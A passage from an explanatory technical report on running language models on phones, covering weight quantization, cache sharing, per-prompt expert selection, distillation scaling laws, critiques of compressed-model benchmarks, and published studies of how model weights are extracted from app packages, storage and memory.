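where S is the number of training tokens per byte of compressed weights. A model with 3 billion weights at 2 bits and 14 trillion training tokens, roughly Apple's 2025 phone model, has an S of about 18,700, for which the formula gives 50 percent. The formula is typically off by about 9 percentage points, and their largest test model had 2.2 billion weights, so this is a rough estimate. Apple's 2025 report mentions only that the quantized training took fewer iterations than the original training. A bad choice costs most when the weights have very few bits. At 1 bit, Dremov and colleagues estimate that a model with the best share can match one with a 10 percent share using about half the computation.

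### Adapters that repair some of the damage

After the quantized training, Apple freezes the compressed weights and adds low-rank adapters, small extra tables that learn to compensate for the remaining errors. Where a layer used to multiply its input x by the table W̃, it now calculates

y = W̃x + B(Ax).

Suppose W̃ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or 4.2 million weights. With an adapter of rank 32, the table A reduces the 2,048 input numbers to 32, and B expands those to 2,048 again. The two together have 131,000 weights, 3 percent as many as W̃. Apple's 2025 toolkit for app developers used rank 32, though the recovery adapters may have a different rank. If each adapter weight has 16 bits, the adapter takes up a quarter as much memory as the 2-bit table it repairs, so a much larger adapter would cancel out most of the saving.

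Apple reported that after compression and repair, the model scored about 4.6 percent lower on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.5 percent higher on MMLU. The finished product includes the adapters, so someone who copied only the compressed base weights would get a somewhat worse model than the one Apple's customers use.

### Sharing the cache

The phone also has to store information about the conversation so far. For every token, each layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find out which earlier tokens are relevant, and takes information from their values. Keeping these lists in a key-value cache avoids calculating them again for each new token. The cache takes up

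2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

where the heads are parallel units within a layer that make separate comparisons. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, which makes 65,536 numbers per token. At 16 bits, a conversation of 4,096 tokens fills 537 megabytes. One of 128,000 tokens would need about 17 gigabytes, more than the model's own weights at 16 bits.

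Apple stores the cache at 8 bits, which halves its size. It also divided its 2025 phone model into two blocks, with 62.5 percent of the layers in the first and 37.5 percent in the second. The layers in the second block all reuse the keys and values from the last layer of the first block instead of storing their own, which makes the cache 37.5 percent smaller. With both methods, Llama-3-8B's cache would shrink from 537 megabytes to 168.

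Sharing also makes the first word of an answer appear sooner. The layers in the second block use nothing from earlier tokens except the shared keys and values, which the first block computes. The phone can therefore skip the second block for every prompt token except the last, which has to pass through every layer to produce the first word of the answer. Apple says this cuts the wait by about 37.5 percent.

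### Keeping most of the weights in flash

These methods make a 3-billion-parameter model fit comfortably. They are not enough for AFM 3 Core Advanced, whose 20 billion parameters would need 5 gigabytes of working memory even at 2 bits, so Apple keeps this model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps. The 1 to 4 billion parameters active at a time take only 0.25 to 1 gigabyte of that memory at 2 bits.

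Most large models that use only some of their weights at a time are mixtures of experts, like Apple's 2025 teacher, and pick new experts for every token. That works well when all the experts are in working memory, but flash storage is much slower. If flash delivers 3 gigabytes per second and the model has 3 billion active parameters at 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes, loading them takes a quarter of a second. A 300-token answer would spend 75 seconds on loading if every token needed a completely new set, but only a quarter of a second if one set served for the whole answer.

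Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, tried the ordinary method on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, using an open model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The model has 40 layers, and the router picks 8 of the 256 experts in each, so a single token uses 320 experts. If none of them is in working memory, the phone has to load 566 megabytes. A cache of recently used experts helps only if it is large enough. In five recorded runs, the model always used at least 312 other experts before it returned to the same one, so a cache with room for 303 discarded every expert before the model needed it again. A cache with room for 341 held the right expert 39 percent of the time.

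A model whose files take up 20 gigabytes ran in less than 3 gigabytes of memory, so the method solves the problem of space. But the phone wrote only about 2 to 3 tokens per second, and in one run of 512 tokens it loaded 319 gigabytes of expert weights in a little over five minutes. Shams estimated that the whole phone used 26.5 percent of its battery per hour. He also had to stop one series of tests at the twelfth request because the phone had warmed up beyond its normal state.

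Flash caused only part of the slowness. The larger cache reduced loading by about 40 percent, but in most of the valid comparisons it cut the time by only 8 to 16 percent, and in one the phone got slower. Shams's software also processed prompts one token at a time. Apple's engineers could surely make an ordinary mixture of experts run faster, but flash storage would still limit its speed.

### Choosing weights for each prompt

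Core Advanced avoids the problem by choosing experts when it reads the prompt and keeping them for a while. Apple based the design on a method by its own researchers, which Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, tested on models of 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters. The method removes parts of the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of a model's weights. In simplified form, such a block calculates

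F(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂,

where σ is a simple function that the block applies to each number separately. The first table, W₁, produces a long list of intermediate numbers, and W₂ combines them into the output. Each intermediate number depends on one column of W₁ and affects the output through one row of W₂. If the phone leaves that number out, it doesn't need to load either.

A small language model with 302 million parameters reads the prompt and scores every intermediate number in every layer. The large model keeps only the highest-scoring ones, which leaves 3 billion active parameters, and answers the prompt as if it were an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Hou and colleagues trained the two models together. They first divided ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to select the weights for predicting the next one, then trained on several million prompts with answers.

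They compared the result with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, a 3-billion-parameter model that they had permanently pruned from a larger one and then distilled, and the full 9-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better. AlpacaEval tests open-ended answers, and the other columns test programming, mathematics and knowledge.

| Model | Coding | MATH | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
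| Ordinary, 3 billion | 34.3 | 31.8 | 61.8 | 27.3 |
| Permanently pruned and distilled, 3 billion | 37.7 | 32.7 | 62.8 | 30.0 |
| 3 of 9 billion, chosen for each prompt | 42.0 | 36.7 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| Ordinary, 9 billion | 44.2 | 37.3 | 67.8 | 38.6 |

Choosing weights for each prompt closed most of the gap between the small and large models in coding, mathematics and knowledge, even though the ordinary small model had trained on nearly twice as much text. It closed only about a third of the gap on AlpacaEval, which is less encouraging for phones, where people mostly want help with writing.

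Hou and colleagues also found that prompts from the same field activate similar weights. Mathematics and physics prompts shared many weights, while history and law prompts used others, though nearly all prompts used the same weights in the first layer. When the researchers used a one-line task description, such as an instruction to write Python code, to choose a single set of weights for the whole task, scores mostly changed by less than a percentage point. One choice could therefore plausibly last for a whole answer. Selecting and loading the weights took about a tenth of a second, but they measured this on data-centre GPUs, so the experiment doesn't show how long loading from a phone's flash storage would take.

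Apple changed the method in several ways for Core Advanced. A large share of the weights are now shared experts that are always active, which leaves less to load for a new prompt. The model also periodically reselects the other experts while it writes, presumably because a long answer can move away from the prompt's subject. Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each feature, such as 1 billion for Siri's new voices and dictation.

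### Measurements on a Mac

The best independent figures for Core Advanced come from Simon, who measured it in October 2026 on one MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 gigabytes of memory. A phone has less memory, a smaller battery and no fan, so his results for memory and energy may not apply to phones.

The file with the experts takes up 4.95 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per weight for 20 billion parameters, the same as in Apple's 2025 phone model. The model chose new experts about every 32 tokens. In the earlier example, where loading a full set takes a quarter of a second, a 300-token answer would need at most 2.5 seconds of loading, compared with 75 seconds if the model chose new experts at every token. The flash file contains all the experts, but working memory holds only some of them at a time, so an attacker who could read only the memory would have to collect the experts over many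 different prompts.

Two seconds after a long request, Apple's software still held 2.0 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte), including 0.7 GiB for safety models in a separate process. For a comparable open model with a conventional design, Simon measured roughly 15 GiB. The flash design probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the whole expert file would fit into 4.6 GiB. Most of the rest must come from the open model's larger or more precise weights.

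The Neural Engine drew 4.2 watts while the model processed a prompt and 3.8 while it generated text. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced used about a third of the energy of the best open model Simon ran, but it scored lowest of the four models tested. The energy figure covers every attempt, right or wrong, so the advantage per correct answer must be smaller. Twenty problems are too few for a precise ranking, but the low score is unsurprising because Apple's developer guide lists basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning among the uses to avoid.

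## How much quality is lost at each size

The low mathematics score that Simon measured for Core Advanced reflects the combined effect of the number of weights, the bits used for each and the training. To separate these causes, researchers train many models that differ in only one respect and fit a curve to the results. The curves usually predict a model's average next-token loss over a large amount of text. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 10 percent.

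### Predicting how good a student will be

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, describe ordinary training without a teacher by the formula

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. More weights and more text both lower the loss, but with diminishing returns, and no amount of text removes the part that comes from having few weights.

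To find the corresponding formula for distillation, the researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. Their losses followed

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ,

with new values for the constants, all of them positive. L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Everything after L_T measures how badly the student imitates its teacher. This imitation gap shrinks when the student has more weights or more tokens to learn from.

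The formula includes the teacher's loss but not its size. Busbridge and colleagues found that two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one is small and trained for a long time and the other is large and trained briefly. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

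If a teacher improves, its loss L_T falls, which helps the student. But the imitation gap grows, because a better teacher makes finer distinctions that a small student has trouble reproducing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's loss falls from 2.2 to 2.1 while the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25. The student's loss then rises from 2.30 to 2.35. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues observed that, beyond a certain point, better teachers produced worse students of the same size.

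An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size alone determines the best size for the teacher. That can work as a rule of thumb if all the available teachers had similar training for their size. In the newer formula, a teacher's usefulness depends on how its loss compares with the loss the student could have reached by itself, so a student trained for longer can make use of a better teacher.

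A phone maker's strongest model therefore isn't necessarily the best teacher for a model with 3 billion weights. But the experiments cover only one form of distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text from the start of its training. They provide little evidence about students that learn from a strong model's written answers at a later stage of training, the method Apple reportedly used with Gemini.

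### When a teacher is worth its cost

Using a teacher also takes computing time. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running one takes roughly two. A teacher three times as large as the student therefore doubles the computation per training token, and a dense teacher with 60 billion weights would multiply it by nearly eight for a student with 3 billion. Apple's 2025 teacher was a mixture of experts, which avoided most of this extra computation.

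Busbridge and colleagues found that if a company has to train a teacher for only one student, it always does better to use the same computation to train the student in the ordinary way. Distillation can work better if the teacher already exists, or if the company also needs it for something else, such as running it on a server. Apple and Google are both in that position. Even then, ordinary training catches up after a certain number of tokens. That number grows with the size of the student, so smaller models stop benefiting sooner.

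The formula can't be used to determine how much distillation improved Apple's 2025 phone model, because Apple distilled it on nearly three times as many tokens as in the longest of these experiments, and only at the end of its ordinary training.

### Three ways to fill 1.5 gigabytes

A phone maker who can spare 1.5 gigabytes for weights could fit a model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each, 6 billion at 2 bits or 12 billion at 1 bit. Memory would limit all three to the same speed when generating text, but the larger models need more arithmetic and would take longer to process a prompt.

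In their study of quantization-aware training, Dremov and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, using 757 quantized training runs. One part depends only on the number of weights, and another is a penalty for coarse rounding that no amount of training removes. The table shows the loss the formula predicts for the three models (lower is better) at two training budgets: the computation needed to train the 3-billion model on 1 trillion tokens, and on 14 trillion, about as many as Apple used in 2025. For the same computation, the 6-billion model gets half as many tokens and the 12-billion model a quarter.

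| Model | Loss due to size | Lasting rounding penalty | Total loss, small budget | Total loss, large budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion at 4 bits | 0.53 | 0.01 | 2.192 | 2.155 |
| 6 billion at 2 bits | 0.46 | 0.06 | 2.205 | 2.149 |
| 12 billion at 1 bit | 0.39 | 0.16 | 2.285 | 2.206 |

Going from 4 bits to 2 gains 0.07 from the additional weights and loses 0.05 to rounding, so it helps if the model is trained enough to use those weights. Going from 2 bits to 1 gains 0.06 and loses 0.10. The formula is typically off by about 0.02, so 4 bits and 2 bits are practically tied and 1 bit is clearly behind. A difference of 0.05 means the model assigns about 5 percent less probability to the real next token. All three models are larger than any in the experiments, so these figures are extrapolations.

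Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Meta reached a similar conclusion in *ParetoQ* using a different method. They trained finished models further with rounding, on 10 billion tokens for 3 and 4 bits and 30 billion for fewer bits. For a given file size, 2-bit, 3-bit and ternary (three values per weight) models did about equally well, and generally better than 4-bit or 1-bit models. For example, a 2-bit model with 1 billion weights scored 1.8 points higher than a 4-bit model with 600 million, despite having a smaller file.

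They also quantized Llama-3-8B to several precisions and averaged its scores on five tests of common sense and simple science. It scored 74.6 at 16 bits, 71.2 at 2 bits, 69.0 with ternary weights and 64.1 at 1 bit. Rounding the weights to 2 bits without further training reduced the score to 35.7, close to the score of about 35 that random guessing would give.

The best evidence for 1-bit weights comes from *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026). They trained three models from scratch, of about 7.8 gigabytes each. The two quantized models were trained with rounding almost from the beginning. Higher scores are better.

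| Test | 4 billion, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.0 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |

The 1-bit model scored highest on nine of the twelve tests in the full comparison. The 4-bit model scored highest on GSM8K, IFEval and HellaSwag (a test of common sense).

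Maskey and colleagues gave every block of 64 weights its own scale, whereas Dremov and colleagues used one scale for a whole row of a table. Maskey and colleagues also chose the permitted values to fit the distribution of the weights instead of spacing them evenly. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement. The additional scales add a quarter of a bit per weight, so 1.5 gigabytes would hold only 9.6 billion "1-bit" weights. By Maskey and colleagues' formula, that model would be equivalent to one with about 3.0 billion weights at full precision. Filling the same space with 2-bit weights would give the equivalent of 2.6 billion, and 4-bit weights would give 2.0 billion.

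The comparison also favoured large models because all three models were apparently trained on the same 150 billion tokens, so training the 31-billion-weight model took nearly eight times as much computation as training the 4-billion-weight one. The larger model was trained on only about five tokens per weight, compared with well over 4,000 for Apple's 2025 phone model. Dremov and colleagues found that models become harder to quantize the longer they train, so a 1-bit phone model might lose more quality than the 31-billion-weight model did.

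For a phone maker that can train for a long time, 6 billion weights at 2 bits looks like the safest choice. With short training, 3 billion weights at 4 bits is as good or slightly better, and it needs half the arithmetic. Twelve billion weights at 1 bit might still be best with finer scales, but nobody seems to have shown that at this size with training as long as a phone maker's.

The choice is also tighter than the arithmetic suggests, because all of these studies kept the vocabulary tables at higher precision. A table for 150,000 tokens with 2,048 numbers each takes 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two fifths of the budget. Storing it at 4 bits, as Dremov and colleagues did, reduces that to 0.15 gigabytes.

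### A 27-billion model in 4 gigabytes

In July 2026 the startup PrismML released two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba that takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), the ternary version takes up 5.9 gigabytes and the 1-bit version 3.9. The company presents the ternary version as a laptop model and the 1-bit version as small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro, where an app can use about 6 of the phone's 12 gigabytes of memory.

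Bonsai is a compressed version of Qwen. It keeps the same architecture and all 27 billion weights but stores them in fewer bits, whereas a distilled student usually has far fewer weights than its teacher. Bonsai's scores therefore show the effect of using fewer bits, not fewer weights. The company ran the tests itself on 15 benchmarks and let the models write out their reasoning before answering.

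| Ability | Qwen3.6, 54 GB | Ternary, 5.9 GB | 1-bit, 3.9 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The averages are 95 and 90 percent of the original's. PrismML concludes that mathematics and coding are "nearly untouched" and that tool use stays within a few points, but the table shows that the 1-bit version loses 14 points on tool use.

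The claim about mathematics is also misleading, though less obviously. The original model scored close to the maximum, so even a small loss in points meant a large increase in failures. If the scores are read as percentages of tasks solved, the original failed 4.7 percent of the mathematics tasks and the 1-bit version failed 8.3 percent, an increase of 77 percent. This was the largest increase in any area. Failures rose by 70 percent in tool use, by about 60 percent in coding, instructions and knowledge, and by 47 percent in vision. On harder mathematics problems, which the original would fail more often, the loss in points would probably be larger too.

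The 1-bit file is about as large as the versions of Gemini Nano that Google ships, so its size is realistic for a phone, but the model would be slow to use. A phone whose memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second could generate at most about 15 tokens per second. The scores depend on written reasoning, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least five and a half minutes.

### What an average of 98 percent left out

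In September the company followed with a ternary version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B, which it called practically "lossless". PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* gives an average score of 83.9, which is 98.2 percent of the original model's 85.4. The tests included tool use, where the score fell by only about two points.

Two months later, when PrismML had an improved version to sell, it published results for longer tasks in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, which compares all three models. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, Terminal-Bench tests whether it can work with a command line, and AppWorld tests whether it can carry out everyday tasks using several apps.

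| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| DeepSWE | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |

The September model kept nearly all of its ability to solve self-contained programming problems (LiveCodeBench), but it lost almost half of its score on AppWorld and all of its score on DeepSWE. Small errors accumulate over many steps. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, an overall success rate of 93.2 percent requires each step to succeed 99.6 percent of the time, while a rate of 51.2 percent requires 96.7 percent. A test of single steps would show a difference of only about three points, which is easy to overlook in an average.

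Bonsai 2.5 recovered most of the loss with the same number of bits per weight. *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company changed only the training after compression, so that the model makes better use of tool results and changes course after a failure. Low-precision models can therefore do these tasks, at least with 27 billion weights, but the earlier training had not prepared the compressed model for them.

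Independent tests are scarce, and none seems to exist for the July models. *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) compared Bonsai 2, the September model, with a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 on 47 messages to an AI agent. For each message, the model had to choose a tool, a mode of working, and how much of the stored facts and the conversation the agent should consult. The 4-bit version got all three right for 19 messages, and Bonsai 2 did for 12.

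The whole difference came from scope, which Bonsai 2 got right 18 times and the 4-bit version 28 times. Bonsai 2 often failed to notice that a message referred to something said earlier. The two were equal on tools, and Bonsai 2 was slightly better on modes. This is a small test on one person's own task, and Bartlett ran it without written reasoning, which the company's tests included. It is still a useful warning, because every assistant has to follow a conversation. Cornelißen reports that the September model also got stuck in loops during long tasks and that several users on the forum Hacker News found "near-lossless" exaggerated. PrismML lists excessive thinking and repetitive loops among the problems it fixed in November.

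### What fewer weights cost

Phone models differ from server models mainly in having fewer weights, which may damage different abilities than using fewer bits per weight does. Maskey and colleagues' models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights allow a rough comparison of sizes, because both had the same kind of training. The larger model has coarser weights, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of size.

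Going from 12 billion weights to 4 billion lowered the score for physical common sense by only 2 points, from 76.9 to 75.0. Instruction following fell by 12 points. School mathematics fell by 21, to little more than half its original score. The knowledge score fell from 50.9 to 33.2 on a test where guessing gives 25, so the smaller model kept only a third of the larger one's margin over guessing. Some of that drop may come from the multiple-choice format, which small models with little training often have trouble with regardless of what they know.

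The differences were smaller in the experiments by Hou and colleagues at Apple, whose models scored much higher overall. Their ordinary 3-billion-parameter model scored 22 percent lower than the 9-billion-parameter one in coding and 15 percent lower in mathematics. In knowledge it scored 14 percent lower, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. The small model had trained on more text, so the loss from size alone is probably larger. The two studies suggest that small models retain everyday common sense but are much worse at coding and mathematics. The results for knowledge are less consistent.

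Neither study measures unaided factual recall, which matters a lot for a phone assistant. MMLU offers four answers to choose from, and recognizing the right one is easier than producing it. Recall should fall quickly as models shrink, because a model can't work out a fact missing from its weights, such as a stranger's date of birth, the way it can work out a sum in small steps. For the same reason, writing out its reasoning should help a model much less with facts than with mathematics, while a search tool should help a lot with facts.

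### Apple's comparison with its own older model

Apple hasn't published results that would place its current phone models on any of these curves. Its own graders compared answers from AFM 3 Core and the 2025 phone model on instruction following, truthfulness and presentation. Apple reports that the graders preferred the new model on 45.6 percent of text prompts and the old one on 23.3 percent. They presumably had no preference on the remaining 31 percent.

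The comparison shows that one small model is better than another of about the same size. It doesn't measure how far either falls short of a teacher model, or separate the effect of distillation from that of better data or longer training. Apple also tested Core Advanced against its older speech systems. With 1 billion active parameters, the model scored 4.15 for its voice on a five-point scale, up from 3.87, and graders preferred its dictation by 44.7 percent to 17.6 percent. These improvements are useful, but they concern speech, not knowledge or reasoning.

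The same evaluation gives only indirect evidence about the gap between phone and server, because it compared each model with its own predecessor. Excluding ties, the phone model AFM 3 Core won 66 percent of its text comparisons, and the server model AFM 3 Cloud won 88 percent. For questions about images, the figures were about 61 percent on the phone and 80 percent on the server. These percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Apple's server models improved more in a year than its phone models did.

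## Taking weights from storage and working memory

After compressing the model, the maker distributes the file of weights to millions of devices in an app package, a system update or a separate download. The device keeps the file in storage and loads the weights into working memory to run the model. Who can read the weights depends on where they are.

| Where the weights are | Who can read them | What encrypting the file changes |
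| --- | --- | --- |
| App package or public firmware image | Anyone who downloads it | The reader also needs the key |
| Storage of a phone | The app or system service that uses the model, and anyone with root access | The reader also needs the key |
| Storage of a desktop computer | Usually the computer's owner | The reader also needs the key |
| Working memory while the model runs | The program that runs the model, the operating system, and anyone with root access | Nothing |

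Only protected hardware, such as a TEE, would change the last row.

### Finding a model in a package

An Android app is an archive that anyone can unpack, and a model inside it is usually easy to spot. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains why models are easier to copy than ordinary software. Developers compile ordinary software into machine instructions, and reconstructing the original program from them is laborious. A model normally comes as a structured file that lists its layers and weights, because a separate program, the inference engine, has to read it. Only a few engines are in common use, most are open source, and each has its own recognizable file format.

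Copying such a file often gives the thief a model that runs. Training it further takes more work, because some phone formats don't support the necessary calculations. REOM, a tool from *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models*, converted 92.6 percent of 244 models from Google's phone format into a format that supports them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that some compilers merge a model's layers and disguise the operations, so the usual methods of reconstruction fail. But a thief who only wants to use a model may not have to reconstruct it. According to the same review, the tool from *DEMISTIFY* extracts models from apps and generates scripts to use them.

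Searching app packages will miss most language models, because a file of several gigabytes is too large for an ordinary package and the app has to download it after installation. Some apps already did this with much smaller models. The survey in *Mind Your Weight(s)* found 109 Android apps that contained the software for running a model but no model.

### A Google model taken from a Pixel 6

A downloaded model still ends up in the phone's storage, where Guyomard and colleagues at the French company Skyld AI found the one used by Google's SafetyCore. This Android system service, introduced in November 2024, recognizes nudity in pictures so that Google Messages can blur them. It runs the model on the phone for privacy. The researchers used a Pixel 6 with Android 15 and searched the files that the service had downloaded, which an ordinary app could not have done. Google had not encrypted the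 model, and they recognized it by its format.

They then had to work out how to use the model. Its input had the dimensions of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, and its output was four numbers. Some of these numbers rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, but all four stayed below it for harmless ones, which was enough to identify the model's task as detecting explicit pictures.

Google had quantized the weights to 8 bits, but this doesn't protect them either. The file has to include the scale and the zero point because the phone needs them too, and anyone can use them to turn the stored whole numbers back into approximate weights. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt the whole model this way and found that it behaved without significant difference from the quantized one.

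This is good evidence that someone can read a Google system model from the storage of a real phone. But the model is a small image classifier, and a different system service manages Gemini Nano, so Google may store the language model more carefully.

### Why encryption doesn't protect the copy in use

A developer can encrypt the model file so that it looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. Nayan and colleagues list ready-made tools for this from Apple and Samsung, both using the standard AES cipher. Decryption adds little delay. On the development board Wang and colleagues used, decrypting the 8 gigabytes of Llama-3-8B added 0.9 seconds to the startup time.

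However, the phone has to decrypt the file to run the model, so it also needs the key. Some developers put the key in the app package, where an attacker can find it along with the model. A developer can hide the key better, for example by having the app fetch it from a server, but an attacker who controls the phone can still start the app, wait until it has decrypted the model, and copy the model from working memory. Encrypting the file twice or using a stronger cipher doesn't prevent this.

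Even Apple's AI accelerator has to compute with the real weights. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) found that the accelerator expands compressed weights into ordinary 16-bit numbers before multiplying them. Bryngelson also decoded the accelerator's undocumented program format and compression scheme, so a maker can't rely on an unusual format to keep the weights secret. The measurements come from Macs with M1 and M5 chips, while the findings about iPhone chips come from analysing Apple's software.

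Encryption is still useful against large-scale theft. One person can automatically unpack thousands of apps and collect every unencrypted model in them. To get encrypted models, an attacker normally has to install each app, get it to use its model, and find the model in memory. Nayan and colleagues therefore consider even traditional encryption highly effective against mass extraction.

### What a survey of 46,753 apps found

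*Mind Your Weight(s)*, which researchers at Northeastern University presented at a security conference in 2021, was the first large attempt to measure all this. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese app stores. Their software found models in 1,468 of the apps, though it missed 30 of 219 apps that they already knew contained models. Phones did not yet have useful language models, and most of the models they found recognized faces, identity cards or printed text.

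To tell whether a file was encrypted, the software measured its entropy, that is, how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. A file that uses all 256 values equally often has an entropy of 8. Encrypted files come very close to that, while unencrypted models in the sample mostly lay between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers counted a file as encrypted from 7.99 upwards, after ruling out compressed files, which also have high entropy.

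By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41 percent, did not protect their models at all. The unprotected share was 74 percent on Google Play and 34 percent on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied the largest of the three collections. The researchers suggest that developers in China were more aware of the risk or faced a greater one.

They then tried to extract encrypted models by running the apps on a phone and searching the memory. Their tool usually searched just before an app released a large block of memory, because by then the app had finished decrypting the model. Of the 15 extracted models they describe individually, they caught 12 this way. One lending app had encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package too, but the unencrypted models still turned up in memory.

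The researchers selected 82 apps and got 29 of them to run their models. They obtained the model from 18 of the 29, or 62 percent, although the paper gives 66 percent. Because many apps use the same purchased models, those 18 extractions affected 347 apps. The models were 20 megabytes or less, which is tiny by today's standards.

The researchers deliberately used a simple tool and expected it to miss some models, so the other 11 aren't evidence that any protection worked. They informed 12 major vendors. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

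### What happened when others tried again

Nayan and colleagues repeated parts of this work for their 2024 review, using about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, but only about 3,000 distinct ones, because many apps contained the same files. They could read 48.8 percent of all the models, and 33.8 percent of the distinct ones, without decryption. The readable share rose between 2020 and 2023, despite the earlier warnings. These are percentages of models, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's 41 percent, which is a percentage of apps.

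Many developers use unmodified open models, so a readable model may already be public. Each of these open models probably appears in many apps, which would help explain why the readable share is higher when each copy is counted separately. Neither study established how many of the readable models were proprietary.

Copying models from memory went much worse. The tool from the earlier study recognized only two kinds of model file, which included just 27 of the encrypted models. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten and got no complete, usable models. Some apps blocked the tool or never ran their model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. It was also hard to tell where a model began and ended in memory.

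They had similar trouble with other published attacks. Their overview lists 25, including attacks that use hardware signals or a model's answers. Source code was available for 10, and they reproduced the results of 8. Two graduate students had up to a week to get each one to work. Several of the tools that worked couldn't handle models from real apps.

*SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field two years later and also concluded that many attacks depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models. Research papers therefore make it look easier than it is to collect encrypted models from hundreds of apps.

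The results of the two studies may not exaggerate the danger to one valuable model. In both studies, a common obstacle was getting an app to run its model at all, and the earlier researchers succeeded with only 29 of 82 apps. An attacker who wants one particular app's model can register an account, study the app for weeks and adapt the tool to it. Most of the causes of the ten failures would only delay such an attacker. A language model would also be easier to find in memory than a 60-kilobyte face detector, because it is larger than almost anything else there.

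### What sandboxes, signatures and seals prevent

The sandbox that keeps apps out of each other's files and memory doesn't protect the weights from someone with root access, because the operating system enforces the sandbox. It also doesn't stop someone from unpacking the app package on another computer.

Code signing lets a phone check that software comes from its stated maker and that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't hide the contents. Apple signs its firmware images, the files an iPhone uses to install its operating system, but anyone can download an image and look for models in it.

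Apple also keeps the core of its operating system on a sealed volume, a part of storage that is read-only while the device runs. The device checks the seal when it starts, so a change to the sealed files doesn't survive a restart. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of attacker with root access. The first has it on an otherwise normal iPhone and can read every model on the sealed volume but can't alter any. The second controls the startup process through a jailbreak and can also suspend the seal.

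Signatures and seals thus protect a model against changes but not against copying. They also don't cover every model the same way, because Apple downloads some models separately and keeps them outside the sealed volume.

### A census of Apple's small models

In November 2026, Agyemang and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic study of the models that Apple ships with its operating systems. They collected 1,137 model files, compiled bundles and loose weight files for Core ML, Apple's software for running models on its devices. 644 came from system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Apple TV, 30 came from an old iPhone X, and 463 came from a jailbroken virtual iPhone, which ran iOS 26.1 as software on another computer.

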